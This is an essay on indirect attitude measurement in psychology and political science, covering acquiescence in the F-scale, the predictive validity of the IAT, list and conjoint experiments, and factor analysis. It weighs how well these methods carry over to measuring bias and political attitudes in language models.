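Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik and their colleagues published the F-scale (F for fascism) in *The Authoritarian Personality* in 1950. They wanted to find people who were receptive to fascist ideas but would deny it if asked, so the items cover subjects such as obedience, honour and discipline without mentioning fascism or minorities. This made the scale an early attempt at indirect measurement, although respondents still rated their agreement openly.

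Agreeing with any item counted as authoritarian. In 1955, Bernard Bass rewrote the items to state the opposite and found that many people agreed with both versions. Some people with high scores were evidently agreeing with sweeping statements of any kind. Less educated people tended to do this more, so the scale could make them look more authoritarian than they were.

A little algebra shows the problem and the usual solution. Let *t* be the answer, on a scale from 1 to 6, that someone would give if they had no habit of agreeing, and let *a* be the amount that the habit adds. Their answer to an original item is *t* + *a*. Their answer to a reversed item is (7 − *t*) + *a*, which the researcher scores as

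7 − (7 − *t* + *a*) = *t* − *a*

If half the items are reversed, the average is *t*. Someone with a *t* of 3.0 and an *a* of 0.8 would score 3.8 on the one-sided scale, above the midpoint of 3.5, but 3.0 on the balanced one. The researcher can also measure the habit of agreeing, *a*, which is half the difference between the average scores on the two sets of items.

The habit of agreeing creates false correlations between scales as well as false levels on each one. Suppose two attitudes are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the habit has a variance of 0.5. Two one-sided scales would then correlate at 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. Adorno and colleagues reported that authoritarian people were also more ethnocentric, but both of their scales were one-sided, so the habit could account for some of that correlation.

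In 1965, Leonard Rorer disputed the criticism, arguing that psychologists had greatly exaggerated the importance of response styles. Reversing an item is also harder than it looks, because someone who thinks children should learn obedience may also think they should learn to question authority, and can agree with both statements without any bias. Robert Altemeyer's scale of right-wing authoritarianism, published in 1981, had items worded in both directions and eventually replaced the F-scale in most research.

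Balanced wording is probably the easiest of these lessons to apply to models. For example, a balanced F-scale would show how much of the rise in scores that Piedrahita and colleagues found in Mandarin came from a greater tendency to agree. Reversed items are better written as positive statements of the opposite view, because adding "not" to the original also tests how well a small model handles negation.

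But the algebra works only if the habit adds the same amount to both kinds of item. Post-training may have taught a model to accept anything that sounds democratic and reject anything that sounds authoritarian. That model would get a low score on the balanced scale and show no sign of acquiescence, but it might be responding to the tone of the words. Balanced items don't remove social desirability, the tendency to give the approved answer, in people or in models.

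### What the Implicit Association Test predicts

Psychologists hoped the Implicit Association Test (IAT) would keep people from simply giving socially approved answers, because it measures response times instead of asking for opinions. To find out whether IAT scores predict anything, they correlated them with other measures, including facial expressions, posture, votes, verdicts in hypothetical trials and the treatment of hypothetical patients.

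Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, combined 122 research reports covering 14,900 people. They compared the IAT's predictions with those of ordinary self-reports:

| Subject of the studies | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Behaviour between Black and white people | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Political preferences | 0.48 | 0.71 |

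The IAT predicted better than direct questions only where people had a strong reason to hide their views. In politics the IAT predicted well, but direct questions predicted better. Most voters are willing to tell a researcher which party they prefer.

The result for race didn't hold up well. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, reviewed only studies of discrimination and concluded that the IAT predicted it no better than simple self-reports did. They estimated a correlation of about 0.15 for the race IAT, which explains roughly 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied that small effects can matter for society if they touch many people, or the same person many times. This is a reasonable argument. If half of a group of employers discriminate, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 57 per cent of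 those with above-average scores do so, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. Over thousands of job applications, that difference would affect many applicants.

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) doesn't help anyone decide which employers discriminate. In their response, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues maintain that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly in all the meta-analyses, however the data are coded. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, reports that estimates of the race IAT's predictive validity fell from 0.39 in a 2001 study to 0.24 in 2009, 0.15 in 2013 and 0.10 in 2019. An IAT does predict people's choices between two soft drinks well, according to the blog's post *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019).

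In 2019, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis of behaviour between groups, with 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. They found that implicit and explicit measures each predicted a little of the behaviour that the other did not. The correlations between implicit measures and behaviour varied enormously, and study design explained more of this variation than the subject or the type of behaviour did. The average correlation was 0.37 in the 13 samples with the best designs, in which the test closely matched the behaviour and both involved comparing two groups, and 0.02 in the six samples with the worst designs. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle therefore seems to apply to implicit measures too, although this conclusion rests on few samples.

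Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to test whether exercises that change people's implicit scores also change their behaviour. Many exercises moved implicit scores, usually by small amounts and in a single session. The effects on behaviour were trivial, and changes in the scores did not account for them. A company that trained its staff until their IAT scores improved would have little reason to expect fairer decisions. AI developers could make the same mistake by training a model until it does well on a word-association test.

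### Undecided voters

One promising use of implicit measures is in politics, because people who haven't made up their minds have no opinion to report. In 2008, Silvia Galdi, Luciano Arcuri and Bertram Gawronski studied 129 residents of Vicenza, a town in Italy divided over the planned enlargement of an American military base. The residents completed a questionnaire and an association test, then repeated both a week later. For those who were undecided at first, the associations predicted which side they later chose, but their stated beliefs did not. For those who had already decided, stated beliefs predicted their later choice.

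Malte Friese and colleagues tested this idea in 2012 on voters in national elections in the United States and Germany. Self-reported attitudes predicted the vote better than implicit ones did, among both decided and undecided voters. The implicit measures predicted decided voters' choices better than undecided voters' choices, the opposite of what the Italian study would suggest. Voters in a national election have usually thought about the parties for years, so an "undecided" voter may have a clearer preference than an undecided resident of Vicenza had about the base.

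Implicit measures can still improve predictions of political choices when race is involved. In the week before the 2008 US presidential election, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked 1,057 registered voters about their choice between Barack Obama and John McCain. Implicit racial preferences predicted that choice even after the researchers controlled for self-reported racial attitudes and conservatism. But they recorded voting intentions, not actual votes, and party affiliation would have been a much better predictor.

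This research gives little support for assuming that indirect measures of a model are closer to the truth. The argument for indirect measures was that they predicted behaviour, but in politics direct questions usually predicted it better. The finding on undecided people is also hard to apply to models. A model that changes sides whenever someone rewords the question may seem undecided, but unless a developer updates it, it will be just as unsettled in the next conversation, whereas a person can reach a decision over time. At most, word associations might predict which side the model will take as a user adds information during one long conversation.

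### Is reasoning a form of self-control?

The IAT leaves people little time to correct a first reaction. Models don't face that time pressure, but many can now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can often turn this on or off. This setting looks like a way to compare a model's first reaction with its considered answer.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran this comparison with Bai and colleagues' word-association test. They chose 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times per model with reasoning and 50 times without. A score of 0 means no stereotyped association, and 1 is the maximum.

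| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the scores of GPT and Claude by more than two thirds and made no significant difference to the other two models. The Claude result is easier to interpret because Apsel and Jones tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with its thinking mode on and off. For GPT they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so some of the change could come from other differences in training. Llama had no reasoning mode, so they told it to think step by step.

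The effect of reasoning also varied by stereotype. It was largest for the association between race and guilt, and almost absent for the one between skin tone and pleasantness. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because words like "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, whereas linking Black people with guilt is widely known to be harmful.

The researchers expected reasoning to weaken a model's word associations because of work in psychology. Some psychologists think implicit bias reflects which ideas a person has often met together, more than any hidden conviction. People pick up such patterns without trying, much as they learn which sequences of letters are normal in an invented language, and they get worse at learning those sequences when they have to explain their reasoning. Other researchers had found the same decline in language models. If word associations are learned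 the same way, reasoning should weaken them too.

A person's IAT score is rather unstable, with a correlation of only about 0.5 between one occasion and the next, while the averages for whole regions are much steadier. Keith Payne and colleagues proposed on these grounds in 2017 that the test reveals more about social environments than about individuals. This account of implicit bias arguably suits a model better than a person, since a model learns from a vast record of which words occur together. A model's word pairings may reveal more about its training text than about what it will do.

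Apsel and Jones then tested the theory with words that have no social content. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness", while "restore" appears near "peace" and "health". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning didn't reduce this tendency in any model, and GPT's and Claude's scores rose slightly, though not significantly. So reasoning doesn't weaken all learned associations. Apsel and Jones think it may instead bring out values that developers emphasised in training. These values include avoiding racial stereotypes but don't cover the word "cause".

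That explanation is plausible, but the second experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The task requires choosing one of two labels for every word. A thoughtful person who had to put either "restore" or "cause" beside "pleasant" would probably choose "restore" too, because the association is the only basis for choosing and nobody objects to using it. The experiment also used only four words of each kind. Apsel and Jones checked that the models rated both kinds as about equally pleasant when asked directly, but a check with so few words could easily miss a difference, and for Claude the difference was close to significant (p = 0.069).

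Reasoning is only a partly convincing analogue of human self-control. A person's quick response comes before most of their efforts at control, whereas a model's answer without reasoning comes from a network that post-training has already changed, so it isn't an uncensored first reaction. Reasoning adds text that the answer then depends on. For example, the model might write that the task resembles a well-known test of prejudice, then distribute the labels evenly and score close to zero. That would be a kind of control, but closer to that of a person who recognises the IAT and slows down on purpose.

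Researchers could find out by reading the reasoning, as Apsel and Jones recommend, and by checking whether reasoning changes decisions that don't resemble a test. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may have only become better at this task while their biases appear in other ways. None of the stereotypes they studied is political, but a political test score obtained with reasoning switched on may not describe a product that runs with it off.

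### Hiding an answer in a count

Political scientists also use the list experiment to get around people's tendency to give socially approved answers. People say only how many items on a list apply to them, so they don't reveal what they think of any one item. In the 1990s, James Kuklinski and colleagues asked white Americans how many things on a list, such as higher petrol taxes, made them angry. For a random half, the list also included a Black family moving in next door. Among white Southerners, the difference between the two groups' average counts implied that about 42 per cent were angry at the idea, probably far more than would admit it to an interviewer.

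Researchers can seldom check such estimates, but a 2011 anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi let them do so. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people how they had voted, using direct questions and several indirect methods, and compared the results with the official count. Direct questions clearly underestimated the vote against the measure, a vote that was awkward to admit in a conservative state. The list experiment came closer to the official count, and two other indirect methods came closer still.

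This protection is expensive. Suppose 30 per cent of people hold the sensitive view. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question estimates this with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, a list experiment with 500 people in each half has a standard error of

√(0.9² / 500 + 0.9² / 500) = 0.057

or 5.7 points. It would need about 15 times as many people to match the direct question. Often the gain isn't worth it. When Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed three decades of list experiments in 2020, they found that dishonest answers to direct questions usually shifted the results by less than ten points, and on some subjects hardly at all.

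The method depends on the researcher not being able to tell what any one person thinks. Someone who answers "three" might or might not have counted the sensitive statement, and the researcher can't show the same person both lists because they would notice the addition. A model doesn't have this protection, because the researcher can show it the short list in one conversation and the long list in another. If it always answers "two" to the first and "three" to the second, and its answers to the other statements haven't changed, the researcher can tell that it counted the sensitive one.

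A list experiment could still produce a different result from a direct question, for reasons unrelated to anonymity. Post-training may have taught a model not to write that it prefers a strong leader to a parliament. The answer "three" contains no such statement, so a human rater would have had no reason to object to it during training. The count could then reveal a tendency that the model has learned not to state directly. But its training data also includes reports of list experiments on people, in which counts usually imply more prejudice than direct answers do, and the model might reproduce that gap by imitating those reports.

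Counting errors are a more ordinary explanation. A researcher can check for them by adding a harmless fifth statement that the model always accepts when asked directly, such as one in favour of public libraries. The average count should then rise by exactly one. If it rises by only 0.7, counting errors could also explain a gap of similar size for the strong leader statement. Letting the model reason would make its counting more accurate. But it would probably then say which statements it accepts, which would make the exercise a set of direct questions again.

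### Changing many details at once

Conjoint experiments hide the purpose of a question differently, by having respondents choose between two candidates, immigrants or policies that differ in several respects. The researcher assigns every detail at random. Nobody can tell from a single choice which detail decided it, so a respondent who prefers the white candidate can cite that candidate's experience as the reason.

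The usual result is the average marginal component effect, the change in the probability that an option is chosen when one detail changes and the others vary at random. For example, respondents might choose between pairs of emergency laws that differ in who approves them, how long they last, what they cost and which party proposes them. If they choose 62 per cent of the laws that need parliament's approval and 38 per cent of the laws that the president can impose alone, the effect of parliamentary approval is 24 percentage points. Because the other details are random, they can't explain the difference.

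Switzerland provided an unusually good test of whether such choices match real ones. Some municipalities there used to decide by secret ballot whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's origin, age, education and so on. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto used the results to estimate how much each characteristic mattered. They then used several survey designs to ask people from the same municipalities about invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics, and published the comparison in 2015.

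The survey experiments closely matched the real effects. The best design, in which people compared two applicants side by side, was within two percentage points of them on average. A sample of students did noticeably worse. LaPiere's letters had failed on a similar subject, but he had asked about a whole group of people, while the Swiss survey described individuals, as the leaflets had. The result only concerns the influence of each characteristic, though, and a survey could get all of these right and still be wrong about how many applicants the voters would accept.

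The design can be used on models with little adaptation, and Freedman and Toni used something close to it to estimate how much weight models give to the attributes of drugs and policies. Models also don't get tired after a thousand comparisons. But the evidence that the method works doesn't extend to models, because Hainmueller and colleagues validated it for Swiss voters, and even Swiss students were a poor substitute for those voters.

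A researcher could repeat the validation with a model that screens applications for a public grant. In the test, the model would choose between pairs of short profiles that mention, among other things, whether the applicant is a trade union or a business association. In the simulated job, it would read complete files and approve or reject them one at a time. If being a union raised the chance of success by ten percentage points in both settings, the short test would be a good guide to this bias. But the results might differ, because the word "union" stands out in a five-line profile, while in a 40-page file the model may give more weight to the budget.

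### Thousands of people and a handful of models

Psychologists give a questionnaire's items to thousands of people, find that those who agree with one item tend to agree with certain others, and treat each cluster of items, or factor, as a trait. Adding up the answers to a scale's items makes sense only because of this pattern. The pattern comes from human upbringing, temperament and social life, none of which a language model has had.

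Ye and colleagues list several ways in which the transfer can fail. One is that a test may lack measurement invariance, meaning that two groups with the same level of a trait answer an item differently. They consider construct equivalence, whether a trait means the same thing for a model as for a person, even more basic. For example, one F-scale item states that an insult to our honour should always be punished. A person who agrees may be thinking of their own honour, but a model has none to defend. Its agreement must therefore have a different source, and there is no reason to expect it to correlate with the same other answers as a person's would.

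The usual check is to repeat the factor analysis on models, but there are too few of them. The F-scale's 30 items have 435 pairwise correlations. The answers of eight models can vary in at most seven independent directions, because once the average is known, the eighth model's deviation from it follows from the other seven. A factor analysis would therefore explain all the variation with seven factors or fewer even if the models had answered at random, and the result might be mistaken for a simple structure.

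Most models are also related to others. They share training text, developers and sometimes each other's outputs. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and the scores of two models from the same family correlate at *ρ*, then for estimating an average they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. Sixteen models in families of four, with a correlation of 0.6, count as 16 / 2.8, or about six. Nobody would validate a personality test on six people.

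Some researchers get more respondents by giving one model many roles or prompts. If the model supports both strict discipline and strong leaders when playing a retired general, and rejects both when playing an art student, the two items will correlate strongly. This correlation shows that the model has learned how such people tend to answer, but not that models which favour strict discipline when they have no role will also favour strong leaders.

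The few results available are mixed. The models that Jung and colleagues tested reproduced some of the correlations between questionnaires found in people, but the scale underlying Einwiller and colleagues' vignettes was not coherent in models. Such results can also depend heavily on which models a study includes.

Researchers could get a better sample by training several hundred small models from scratch on different selections of text, giving them all the same post-training, and testing each without assigning it a role. Small models may not be organised like large ones, but the study would at least show whether attitudes to discipline, honour and strong leaders are correlated in any models. Until then, reporting results for single items is safer than reporting totals. If a model agrees with strict discipline for the young but answers that parliament must vote, averaging the two answers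 hides the difference between them.
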